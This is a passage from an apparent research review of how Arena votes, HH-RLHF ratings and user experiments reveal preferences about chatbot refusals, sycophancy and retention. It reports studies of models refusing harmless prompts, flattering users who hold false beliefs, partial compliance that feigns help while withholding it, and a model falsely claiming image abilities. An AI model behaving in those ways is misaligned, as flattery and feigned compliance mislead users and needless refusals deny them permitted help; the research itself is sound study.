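Refusals of harmful requests tend to lose in Arena, whereas HH-RLHF annotators tend to prefer them to compliance. But the HH-RLHF feature concerns violence and crime, while the Arena examples that Movva and colleagues print are largely requests for sexual or otherwise lurid fiction. The raters also had different goals, since HH-RLHF annotators were helping to train a harmless assistant and Arena voters have usually typed the request because they want the result. The contrast is good evidence that a preference measured in one setting may not carry over to another, but it doesn't show that Arena voters approve of helping criminals.

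### How much a refusal costs

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) studied refusals in 49,938 Arena comparisons, each with a single prompt and two answers. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a language model to sort the rest. He separated ethical refusals, which are based on legality, morality, safety or appropriateness, from technical ones. He also identified disclaimers, in which the model mentions an ethical concern or a technical limit but still attempts the task. The trained model matched his labels 88% of the time on answers not used in training.

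| Kind of answer | Share of all answers | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers, and ethical disclaimers won 27%. Disclaimers appear to do better than ordinary answers overall partly because they often faced refusals.

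Pasch then ran regressions controlling for the two models, the rival's behaviour, the length of both answers and how closely each answer's wording followed the prompt. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21. Style control offsets only the part of this loss due to refusals being short.

To estimate how much voters' dislike of refusals affects the rankings, Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in the 1,000 Arena comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest and recalculated the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick dropped five places, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Reversing a vote counts the refusal as the better answer, so these shifts are larger than they would be if voters were indifferent to refusals. They are still much larger than the score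 gaps between the top models in Arena's ranking.

### Human voters and AI judges

AI judges like the one in AlpacaEval may not share this dislike of refusals. In a second study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) gave the same Arena comparisons to GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B. Both judged ethical refusals far more favorably than the human voters did. The AI judges also declared fewer ties (9% and 3% for ordinary answers, against 31% for people), which raises win rates for all types of answer, so it helps to look also at only the comparisons that did not end in a tie.

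| Kind of refusal | Measure | Arena voters | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Wins, all comparisons | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical | Wins, decided comparisons | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical | Wins, all comparisons | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Technical | Wins, decided comparisons | 26% | 31% | 27% |

With ties excluded, people and AI judges nearly agree about technical refusals but still disagree widely about ethical ones. People penalize a refusal more when the model gives an ethical reason, while both AI judges penalize it less. According to Pasch, the AI judges are more lenient because developers train models to treat ethical refusals as good conduct, and the models apply the same standard when they judge. AI judges are therefore a poor substitute for users in any study of refusals, even if they match users' votes on other questions.

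### Is a vote against a refusal a vote against the value behind it?

A voter who rejects a refusal made on ethical grounds may think the model should have helped, or may have preferred any answer to none, resented being lectured, or thought the model had misread a harmless request. Several results help separate these reasons.

People dislike refusals even when no ethical question arises. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 exchanges with a chatbot. The questions came from a general-knowledge test and excluded polarising subjects such as politics and religion. Some answers were correct, some were made up, and in four of the five groups some were refusals that said only that the system was unable to answer. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less with made-up ones, and least with refusals, even though they rated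 the made-up answers as less accurate. Giving a short reason, such as a lack of relevant information, made refusals more acceptable when they were rare but not when they were frequent.

Similarly, the 16-point gap between Pasch's penalties for ethical refusals (37 points) and technical refusals (21 points) may partly reflect the different prompts that lead to them, rather than the ethical reason itself. When someone asks for today's gold price, the rival model may not know it either, whereas a rival willing to write a story that the first model refused on ethical grounds gives the user exactly what he asked for.

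When a model voiced an ethical concern but still attempted the task, its chance of winning fell by only 7 points in Pasch's regressions, compared with 10 points for a technical disclaimer. Voters seem to have minded these concerns little as long as they got an answer. Prompts that draw a disclaimer are probably milder than those that draw a refusal, so the comparison is not exact, but the difference between 7 points for an ethical disclaimer and 37 for a refusal is still large.

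The wording of a refusal matters too. Pasch found that ethical refusals one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 points higher, and that those that engaged more closely with the prompt also did slightly better. Longer refusals often give reasons or suggest an alternative, so voters may be responding to that content as well as the phrasing.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, varied the response in an experiment. They gave 480 people in the United States a series of requests, each with a harmless or malicious motive to imagine. For a request for classic jokes, for example, a participant might play a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or someone looking for jokes to turn against a particular group. The chatbot then responded in one of five ways:

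- It refused outright.
- It refused and gave a reason.
- It declined but offered related information.
- It gave a vague, general answer without saying that it was holding anything back, which the researchers call partial compliance.
- It answered in full.

Full answers pleased people most and outright refusals least. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again less than half as much as an outright refusal did. Since partial compliance also withholds the specific help, much of the dislike of refusals must come from how the model declines. But partial compliance does give the user some information, so the experiment changed more than the wording. Of the four ways of declining, partial compliance was the best liked but also the least candid, and Zheng and colleagues say that it creates an illusion of compliance. A developer who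 adopted it to win votes would keep its policy on harmful requests but be less open about that policy.

Partial compliance is also rare in practice. The nine models Zheng and colleagues tested seldom used it, and most of the reward models they examined (models that score answers during training) ranked it low. Arena votes therefore provide little evidence of how people would respond to it.

The assigned motive made almost no difference overall. In a further analysis, though, participants with a malicious motive reacted more negatively to refusals than those with a harmless one, the opposite of what one would expect if people mainly resented being wrongly suspected. But participants were rating the chatbot as their assigned character, and a character who wants offensive jokes has reason to be dissatisfied with a refusal. The researchers also couldn't verify that people stayed in character.

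Voters seem to take the reason for a refusal into account. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation filter and found that 70% of ethical refusals were responses to prompts the filter did not flag, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Those refusals won 7% of comparisons and lost 55%. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% and lost 43%, and refusals of prompts about illegal activity won 15% and lost 34%. Part of the penalty therefore seems to reflect disagreement about which prompts the model should refuse, rather than opposition to all refusals.

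Refusals of requests about illegal activity lost more than twice as often as they won. Movva and colleagues found that where their refusal feature was strongest, the losing answer had generally been right to refuse and voters had overwhelmingly picked the unsafe one. The 14-point penalty for avoiding sexual content was unchanged after they removed every comparison containing an explicit refusal, which suggests that it reflects more than a dislike of refusals. Some Arena voters evidently want material that developers would prefer their models not to write.

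Voting for an answer over a refusal doesn't necessarily mean rejecting the developer's value. Arena users vote on answers to their own requests, so someone can believe that chatbots should not help strangers commit fraud and still vote for the answer that helps him with a scheme he regards as harmless. Votes on risky prompts also come only from people who decided to write them. *User preferences for large language model refusals*, which uses Arena data to study how moderation policies affect market share, therefore treats the decision to write a risky prompt as part of the user's choice.

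A cleaner test would vary only the reason for a refusal. The prompt, the rival answer and the refusal's length would stay the same, and the refusal would cite either an ethical concern or a technical limit, assigned at random. A second group would judge answers to other people's prompts instead of their own. Comparing the two reasons would isolate the reaction to the ethical one, and comparing the two groups would show how much of the penalty comes from having wanted the answer. Neither Pasch's votes nor the two experiments include both comparisons.

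### Values that a single answer hides

Refusals leave such a clear trace partly because they are easy to notice. Honesty about what a model doesn't know is harder for users to reward, because its benefit is the false answers they never see. Nahar and colleagues considered whether occasional refusals might make a system's other answers more credible, since a model that sometimes declines presumably answers only when it has good grounds. Participants rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of one that always answered. A developer who trains a model to admit ignorance therefore loses some of users' approval with each refusal and, at least in this experiment, doesn't gain their trust in its other answers.

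The Arena data also include comparisons in which one model claimed that it could generate images and the other said that it couldn't. Movva and colleagues describe the first response as claiming the ability "instead of stating it can't", and the model lost only about 3 points for it. Voters who care about candour would need to know which claim was true to act on that concern, and they may not be able to tell from a text conversation.

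Similarly, Movva and colleagues' method can detect that an answer sounds uncertain but not whether the uncertainty was justified, because the embeddings describe what an answer says and probably not whether it is true. In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points. Some of those answers may have been honest about a hard question and others merely unhelpful, and the regression gives both the same weight. To estimate a preference for honesty, an analyst would have to check the facts in each answer and record whether the model's confidence matched them.

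### Who votes, and what an average conceals

Movva and colleagues had a language model label the same twelve features in five of the datasets so that they could compare preferences. People on Reddit and Arena tended to differ from the annotators of the other three. Flippant jokes made answers more popular on Reddit and Arena but less popular in HH-RLHF. An informal tone did well on Arena but had the largest negative effect of all in PRISM. Reddit users favoured answers that took a critical stance and stressed harms, while Community Alignment's annotators disfavoured them. The settings differed in their prompts as well as their users, so one can't attribute these differences to the people alone. Still, a weight estimated from Arena's self-selected voters may have the wrong sign for another group of users.

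Voters within a single arena differ as well, and an overall estimate can hide this completely. Suppose that half the voters give candour a weight of 0.8 and the other half give it −0.8. When two answers differ by one unit of candour and nothing else, the first group picks the candid answer 69% of the time and the second group 31% of the time:

```
overall share = ½ × 1/(1 + e^−0.8) + ½ × 1/(1 + e^0.8)
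              = ½ × 0.69 + ½ × 0.31
              = 0.50
```

The analyst would therefore report that voters don't care about candour. This happens whenever two groups of the same size have equal and opposite weights, because the shares of each group choosing the candid answer add up to one. If the groups differ in size, the estimated weight matches neither group. With 70% of voters at 0.8 and 30% at −0.8, the candid answer wins about 58% of the votes, which implies a weight of 0.3.

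Repeated votes from the same people can reveal the split. If each person votes on two such pairs and everyone is indifferent, about half will vote the same way both times, whether for candour or against it. In the divided crowd, about 57% will (0.69² + 0.31²), because people with a real preference tend to repeat it. A few hundred voters would be enough to tell 57% from 50%.

Of the seven datasets, only Community Alignment had enough judgments per person for this kind of analysis. Movva and colleagues estimated a separate weight for each annotator on each feature, and assumed that each feature's weights follow a bell curve with its own average and standard deviation.

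| Feature of the answer | Average weight | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 |
| Emphasises sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 |
| Practical suggestions without reframing the question as an ethical or systemic critique | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Emphasises outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 |

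People disagreed most about whether answers should use lists or paragraphs. The researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs, although the average annotator clearly prefers lists. For answers that emphasise sustainability, the average preference is about 1.3 standard deviations below zero, the point of no preference, so by the same reasoning roughly one annotator in ten would favour them. Opinions on sustainability and on cultural or spiritual reflections varied with political leaning, while the preference for lists varied with age, gender and education.

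Outdoor activities, food and an economic framing were among the features on which annotators differed least. Their weights averaged near zero and varied little between people, so most annotators were close to indifferent to them rather than split into opposing camps. It is unknown whether the 31-point loss for refusals on Arena hides such a split.

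## Telling a taste for flattery from other preferences

Flattery is harder to adjust for than length because it depends on whether the user is right. Suppose a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and a chatbot replies that the scientific picture is complex and still debated. The reply is neutral in tone and contains no praise or emoji, so Arena's adjustment for positive tone would barely affect it, but it doesn't correct the user's false belief. A program that counts words can't detect this problem, because the same sentence would be a fair reply to someone who asked whether people work better from home, a question on which experts do disagree.

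*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Meta, includes the vaccine example and a harder one. A tenant whose landlord ignored black mould until her daughter fell ill plans to ruin his ratings from several accounts. Her anger is justified, and a good answer can acknowledge it while pointing out that the plan would mean posting fake reviews. An answer that shares her anger but doesn't object to the plan is flattery, even though the two answers could have most of their sentences in common.

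### Judging the user's claim first

To make this judgment across thousands of conversations, Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader, a language model that follows written rules and worked examples. It first picks out each claim in the user's message and gives it one of seven labels: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of religion or values, or unverifiable (such as "my boss yelled at me today"). It also records how open the user seems to disagreement and how much harm a wrong answer could do. It scores the chatbot's answer last, on a scale from 0 (a strong challenge to the claim) to 6 (explicit validation).

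Together, the two judgments define two kinds of error. An answer shows inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting, and inappropriate pushback if it strongly challenges a valid one.

The researchers applied the grader to comparisons from Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment in which the user had made at least one claim, and measured how often the preferred answer was the more validating one. The last column of the table excludes pairs in which both answers were equally validating.

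| Dataset | Preferred answer more validating | Equally validating | Less validating | Gap | Wins for the more validating answer when the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | 52% |

A 59% share corresponds to log-odds of about 0.36, a modest preference. The share is the same in HH-RLHF and Arena, and the gap is wider in HH-RLHF only because its paired answers differed more often.

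Much of this preference has little to do with flattery. Arena voters punished unwarranted contradiction much more than they rewarded unwarranted agreement. When only one of the two answers wrongly agreed with the user, that answer won 55% of the time. When only one wrongly contradicted the user, it won 26% of the time. A user who is wrongly contradicted has received a bad answer, and voting against it shows a preference for accuracy.

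One can separate the two tastes roughly by comparing users who were right with users who were wrong. When the user is right, the agreeing answer is also the accurate one, so both tastes favour it. When the user is wrong, they pull in opposite directions:

```
gap when the user is right = liking for agreement + liking for accuracy
gap when the user is wrong = liking for agreement − liking for accuracy
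```

Half the sum of the two gaps estimates the liking for agreement, and half the difference estimates the liking for accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report both gaps for users who seemed open to disagreement:

| Dataset | Gap, valid claims | Gap, invalid claims | Implied liking for agreement | Implied liking for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +13.9 | +6.7 | 10 | 4 |
| Arena | +13.4 | −3.5 | 5 | 8 |
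| Community Alignment | +3.2 | +4.1 | 4 | 0 |

By this calculation, open-minded Arena users cared somewhat more about accuracy than agreement, while the paid HH-RLHF annotators cared somewhat more about agreement. The calculation is crude, since valid and invalid claims concern different subjects, and the answers being compared may differ more often for one kind of claim than the other. It also assumes that voters know when they are wrong. A user who believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from space will vote for the answer that agrees because he thinks it is accurate, but his vote is counted as a preference for agreement. Showing half the voters a reliable source on the claim before they vote would reveal how common such votes are.

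Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the largest gaps often occur where agreement is appropriate, but this depends on the kind of claim. On Arena, the gap was 14.2 points for valid factual claims and 23.4 points for invalid claims about morality or other people. For the same kind of invalid claims, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Some of these figures may be due to chance, because the researchers report any category with more than 100 comparisons, and with so few comparisons, chance alone can move a gap by over ten points. Still, they are a reason not to treat Arena's small overall gap as evidence that its voters are immune to flattery.

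The grader also makes mistakes. It matched human verdicts on 92% of 299 test cases and 93% of another 99. But on the actual preference data, two other language models following the same rules agreed with it only 54% and 61% of the time about which of two answers was more validating. The gap was positive with all three models in every dataset, and between 7 and 11 points for HH-RLHF and Arena. If a grader's mistakes are unrelated to the votes, they shrink the estimated gap, so the true preference for validation may be stronger than the table suggests.

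### The earlier finding

The idea that models learn to flatter from human preference data owes much to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They described each pair of answers in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF by 23 features and fitted a Bayesian logistic regression to predict which answer people had preferred. On held-out data, the regression predicted the preferred answer 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features.

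That feature does not distinguish true beliefs from false ones. An answer that agrees with a user who has the facts right also matches his beliefs, and we would expect people to prefer it. The Meta results refine the earlier finding by showing that, in the same dataset, people favoured validation more when the user was right than when he was wrong.

The earlier study has an advantage of its own, though. Sharma and colleagues estimated the effect of matching beliefs with the other 22 features held fixed, whereas the gaps in the Meta study are raw differences. If better-written answers also happen to be more validating, good writing accounts for part of the gap. The two approaches would combine easily in a regression of the kind Arena already runs:

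```
log-odds that A beats B = score(A) − score(B) + style terms
                          + g × validation difference
                          + h × validation difference × (1 if the user is wrong, 0 if right)
```

The coefficient g measures how much validation appeals to users when they are right, and g + h measures how much it appeals to them when they are wrong. A taste for flattery would appear as a positive g + h.

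### Experiments that vary the flattery

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning who gets a flattering chatbot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this with advice about personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where strangers judge who is to blame. The forum had blamed the person telling the story, and participants read an AI response that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's behaviour as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

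The table shows the estimated effect of the flattering version, in points on scales that run up to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
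| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, participants' stated likelihood of using the AI again was 13% higher on average when it was flattering. The version of the paper that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026 has three experiments and 2,405 participants.

These effects are differences between participants who were told their behaviour was fine and participants who were told it was unacceptable. Participants may have disliked the criticism more than they enjoyed the approval. In the second experiment, the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous kinds of conflict, and nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants in the flattering group probably deserved the agreement they received.

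In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot in their comparison. They had 500 American adults describe a personal situation they wanted advice on, then exchange three messages with each of three chatbots. One agreed with the user and supported their views, one presented several perspectives without taking a side, and one questioned the user's reasoning. All three ran on the same version of GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone and formatting, and participants saw them only as Models A, B and C, in random order.

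When asked which of the three chatbots they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. The other two attracted about 25% and 20%, judging by the researchers' test statistic. People who chose the flattering chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging chatbot to say that the flattering one was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that the flattering one gave the most useful advice.

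The same team found a similar pattern in a separate experiment with 391 people. The flattering chatbot scored higher than the neutral one on emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and on making people feel validated (by 0.73). The difference on practical advice and new perspectives was only 0.07, which could be due to chance. In a three-week study with 1,364 participants, people who talked to the flattering chatbot felt more understood from the start than those who talked to the neutral one, and the difference grew over time.

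Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, got the opposite result. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger or how to estimate a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before some decisions, they then talked for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, and before others with one given an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. The instruction raised the share of arguments on the participant's side from 62% to 77% and made the chatbot more agreeable and more flattering in all 30 tasks.

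After each conversation, participants rated its usefulness and how much they enjoyed it on a five-point scale, and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one in a future task. That choice had real consequences for a random 1% of participants. The experiment also varied whether the chatbot ran on GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2, so other effects can be compared with the effect of using a newer model.

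| Outcome | Average | Effect of extra flattery | Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.52 | −0.067 | +0.182 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.51 | −0.034 | +0.120 |
| Wants the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

Extra flattery therefore lowered the chatbot's scores by about a third as much as the newer model raised them. The effects on usefulness and enjoyment are statistically significant, but the effect on reuse is only marginally so, with a 95% interval from a loss of about 3 points to roughly zero. The result rules out a strong preference for this extra flattery, at least in tasks like these, but doesn't show much dislike of it.

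### Why the experiments disagree

The most obvious difference is the subject of the conversations. People estimating a tax bill have little of their self-image at stake compared with people telling a chatbot about a falling-out with a friend. The Meta data support this explanation. Among contested claims, where neither side is clearly right, the preference for validation was stronger in all three datasets for claims about morality or other people than for factual ones.

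| Dataset | Gap, contested factual claims | Gap, contested moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | +7.8 | +19.6 |
| HH-RLHF | +9.8 | +14.7 |
| Community Alignment | +1.1 | +3.3 |

But self-image can't be the whole explanation. When the contested claim was about the users themselves, Community Alignment's American annotators favoured the less validating answer by 14 points. They were taking part in a study of diverse values, and may have been judging what makes a good answer more than what they would enjoy hearing.

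The experiments also started from different amounts of flattery:

| Study | Less flattering version | More flattering version | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Says the user was in the wrong | Endorses users about as often as commercial chatbots do | Flattering |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral, or challenges the user | Agrees with the user and supports his views | Flattering |
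| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary chatbot, already flattering | The same chatbot with an instruction to boost the user's confidence | Ordinary, slightly |

Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models and found that every one gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Their own baseline was a little more one-sided than most. They suggest that existing models may already be near users' "bliss point", the level beyond which more validation pleases less. If so, their results don't conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues. Responses would become more appealing as they went from condemning the user to flattering them as much as a commercial chatbot does, as Cheng and colleagues found, and then the appeal would level off or fall. A random utility model with a single weight for flattery would give a positive estimate in one experiment and a negative one in the other. A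 single weight fails in a similar way for annotators who prefer a neutral answer to either evasion or a firm opinion.

The studies differed in both their subject and their starting level of flattery. Those on personal advice started from little or no flattery, while the one on decisions started from a good deal. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to offer several levels of flattery, from none to extreme, for both personal conflicts and tasks like tax estimates. If the bliss point is the explanation, people discussing their conflicts should also tire of the most flattering version.

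In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the flattering chatbot would presumably have beaten either of its two rivals alone. People who disliked flattery could have split their votes between the rivals, but the flattering chatbot won a majority, which is enough to beat one rival even if everyone who chose the other had switched to that rival. If those people had instead divided in the same proportions as everyone else, the flattering chatbot would have won about 70% of the choices. The alternatives may matter more for Conlon and Schwardmann's measure of reuse, because participants were choosing between a chatbot they had just used and an unspecified different one. Someone who only mildly disliked the first chatbot may not take that gamble.

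Participants may also not have noticed the flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that people described the flattering AI as "objective", "fair" or honest about as often as they did the critical one. In the Ibrahim experiment, people could compare the three styles directly, and those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice, so some of them had evidently noticed the difference. A side-by-side comparison should make flattery easier to detect, but people in that experiment still chose the flattering chatbot most often, so detection alone can't explain why Conlon and Schwardmann's participants preferred less flattery.

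Those participants may have been reacting to something other than flattery, because a chatbot given an extra instruction to support the user's leaning also offers fewer arguments against it. The ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors on tasks with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations. The more flattering one tended to help less, though the difference was not always statistically significant. A participant could enjoy the compliments and still find the conversation less useful because they learned less from it. The estimate of −0.067 combines both reactions. Giving both chatbots the same arguments and varying only the praise would measure the taste for praise separately.

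The flattery of existing models does not by itself show that users want it, because it could have other sources. Conlon and Schwardmann say their results are consistent with companies having already matched the level of flattery users prefer. But inappropriate agreement also rose in two tests that did not require any user to prefer a flattering answer. In one, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an automated judge instructed to reward values such as supportiveness or social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the judge rewarded the opposite of those values. In the other, placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 commercial and open models.

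### Is wanting flattery a preference about values?

Arguably, a taste for flattery is itself one of users' values. Developers have to decide how far a model should go along with a user who is wrong, which means weighing truth against comfort. If people consistently choose the chatbot that tells them what they want to hear, they give candour a negative weight in that setting, even if they wouldn't describe it that way. A developer deciding whether to make a model blunter needs to know that weight to predict how many users the change will put off.

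The other answer is that a choice reflects a preference about values only if the person has some awareness of the value involved. People who call a flattering chatbot objective think they are getting both comfort and truth, so they have not decided that comfort matters more. Their choice is closer to a mistake about capability, like the vote of the man who believes the Great Wall is visible from space. Many participants in the Ibrahim experiment seem to have wanted to feel understood, which is a different preference. It is a legitimate one, and a chatbot can partly satisfy it while disagreeing, as the answer to the angry tenant does.

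The right answer depends partly on what the estimate is for. The negative weight is the relevant one for predicting what users will choose. It is weak evidence of what people think a chatbot should do unless they knew what they were choosing, and even then their immediate preference may differ from what they would prefer on reflection.

Cheng and colleagues came close to separating warmth from agreement in their experiment with imagined conflicts, where they also varied whether the AI wrote like a close friend or like a machine. The friendly tone reduced the flattering version's advantage in intended reuse by 0.57 points, so people may have liked agreement partly as a substitute for warmth. If so, agreement should have less weight for chatbots that are already friendly, and a regression that omits tone will overstate its weight for them.

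Researchers could also easily test awareness by repeating the choice between three chatbots and telling half the participants beforehand that one usually agrees with the user, one presents several views and one looks for flaws. If most of the informed participants still chose the flattering chatbot, they would be knowingly giving up candour, and their choice would count as a value preference on either answer. If most chose one of the others, the original 54.6% would largely reflect a failure to notice the flattery.

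## What retention and ratings reveal

A person who enjoys a flattering answer today may stop trusting the chatbot next month if the advice turns out badly. Votes and short experiments end too early to record that change. Developers can follow the same users for months, so their data might show which of a model's values people still want after months of use. But none of the usual measures shows exactly how well users were served.

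### What each measure counts as success

Retention is the share of users who continue a conversation or return to a product after a set time. Developers use it alongside ratings.

| Measure | What counts as success | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Next message | The user writes again after an answer | The first answer solved the problem, or the user is repeating a failed request |
| Return after a day or a month | Someone who used the product once uses it again | The person returns out of habit, or had no need of it that month |
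| Thumbs rating | A thumbs-up, as a share of all ratings | The few people who rate differ from those who don't |

Thumbs ratings depend heavily on which users click. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, and 1% of satisfied users rate an answer, compared with 4% of dissatisfied users. Half the ratings would then be thumbs down. If a more candid model made dissatisfied users twice as likely to click, its rating would fall even though the same users were still satisfied.

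Developers run A/B tests to find out what causes a change in these measures. They randomly assign each user one of two versions of a product and compare the results. Random assignment rules out the possibility that one version attracted happier users. But if the versions differ in several ways, the test doesn't show which difference caused the result.

Return visits are also a poor measure of rare behaviour. Suppose a developer relaxes a refusal policy that affects 4% of users in a month, and each of those users becomes five percentage points more likely to return. Overall retention rises by only 0.2 points. If about 60% of users normally return, the developer would need roughly 940,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If it compared only users who sent a prompt covered by the old policy, it would need about 1,500 of them per group, drawn from about 37,500 users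 per group.

### How use can rise while the user is worse off

Even a perfectly measured rise in use may not mean that people are better off. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a person as two selves who disagree. The authors had social media in mind, where users scroll through posts or videos. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item, and if that item hooks it, the user automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the product at all, and the authors treat its preferences as what the person really wants.

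Four quantities determine the outcome. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item and would get W from spending that time elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Each item hooks the impulsive self with probability p, which the researchers call the content's moreishness.

A session has two phases. While the reflective self still wants more, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each item brings a net gain of v − W. After that, the user stays only as long as each item hooks the impulsive self. This adds p + p² + p³ and so on, or p/(1 − p) items, and each one wastes time worth W:

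```
expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
expected benefit        = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)
```

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self stays away and the session length is zero. The table shows the results for W = 1 and v = 1.5.

| Content | p | q | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11 | 4 |
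| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| At the limit | 0.83 | 0.90 | 15 | 0 |
| Past the limit | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |

A company that saw sessions grow from 10 items to 14 couldn't tell whether the user's benefit had risen to 7 or fallen to 1. If it kept making the content harder to stop consuming, use would rise until the user gained nothing, then fall to zero when he quit.

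Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish, in which case some moreishness can benefit the user. If v is 1.5 + 0.4p in the example, the user does best at p = 0.5, with sessions of 11 items and a benefit of 6. Sessions are longest at about p = 0.9, with nearly 19 items, but the user gets no benefit. Flattery could plausibly work like this, since some encouragement helps a person and also makes him want to keep talking.

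Unlike a video feed, a chatbot requires the user to type something to continue, which gives the reflective self more chances to intervene. Return visits should also be better evidence than session length, because in the model the reflective self controls them. But a return visit shows only that the expected benefit is positive, so the user in the table comes back whether the benefit is 5 or 1. In a real population, people with better uses for their time would leave earlier, so retention would fall gradually as the benefit shrank, but it could still lag well behind. The model also assumes that the reflective self forecasts the benefit correctly, which is doubtful for someone who doesn't know that the chatbot's advice is bad.

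### Refusals that happen by chance

Refusal is the only value attribute whose effect on continued use has been estimated from ordinary conversations. Simply comparing users who were refused with users who were answered would be misleading, because people who send risky prompts may be more likely to leave whatever the answer. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoids this problem by using the randomness in chatbot responses: the same model, given the same prompt twice, sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. If chance decides which users get the refusal, comparing the two groups is close to running a randomized experiment.

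Kireyev used two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and kept only prompts that a moderation tool had scored as carrying some risk. For each conversation he recorded whether the model's first response was a refusal and whether the user then wrote again. One prompt, a request to GPT-4 Turbo for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog, appeared word for word in ten conversations. The model refused nine times and complied once.

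Matching pairs a refused conversation with an answered one whose prompt has nearly the same embedding and risk score. The difference in how often the two groups continue estimates the effect of refusing. Since many prompts have no close match, Kireyev's main estimate uses all the conversations instead. One statistical model predicts from the prompt how likely the user would be to continue after an answer, and another predicts r, the chance that the chatbot refuses:

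```
surprise = (1 if the user continued, 0 if not) − predicted chance of continuing after an answer

effect = [ sum of surprises over refused conversations
           − sum of r/(1 − r) × surprise over answered conversations ]
         / number of refused conversations
```

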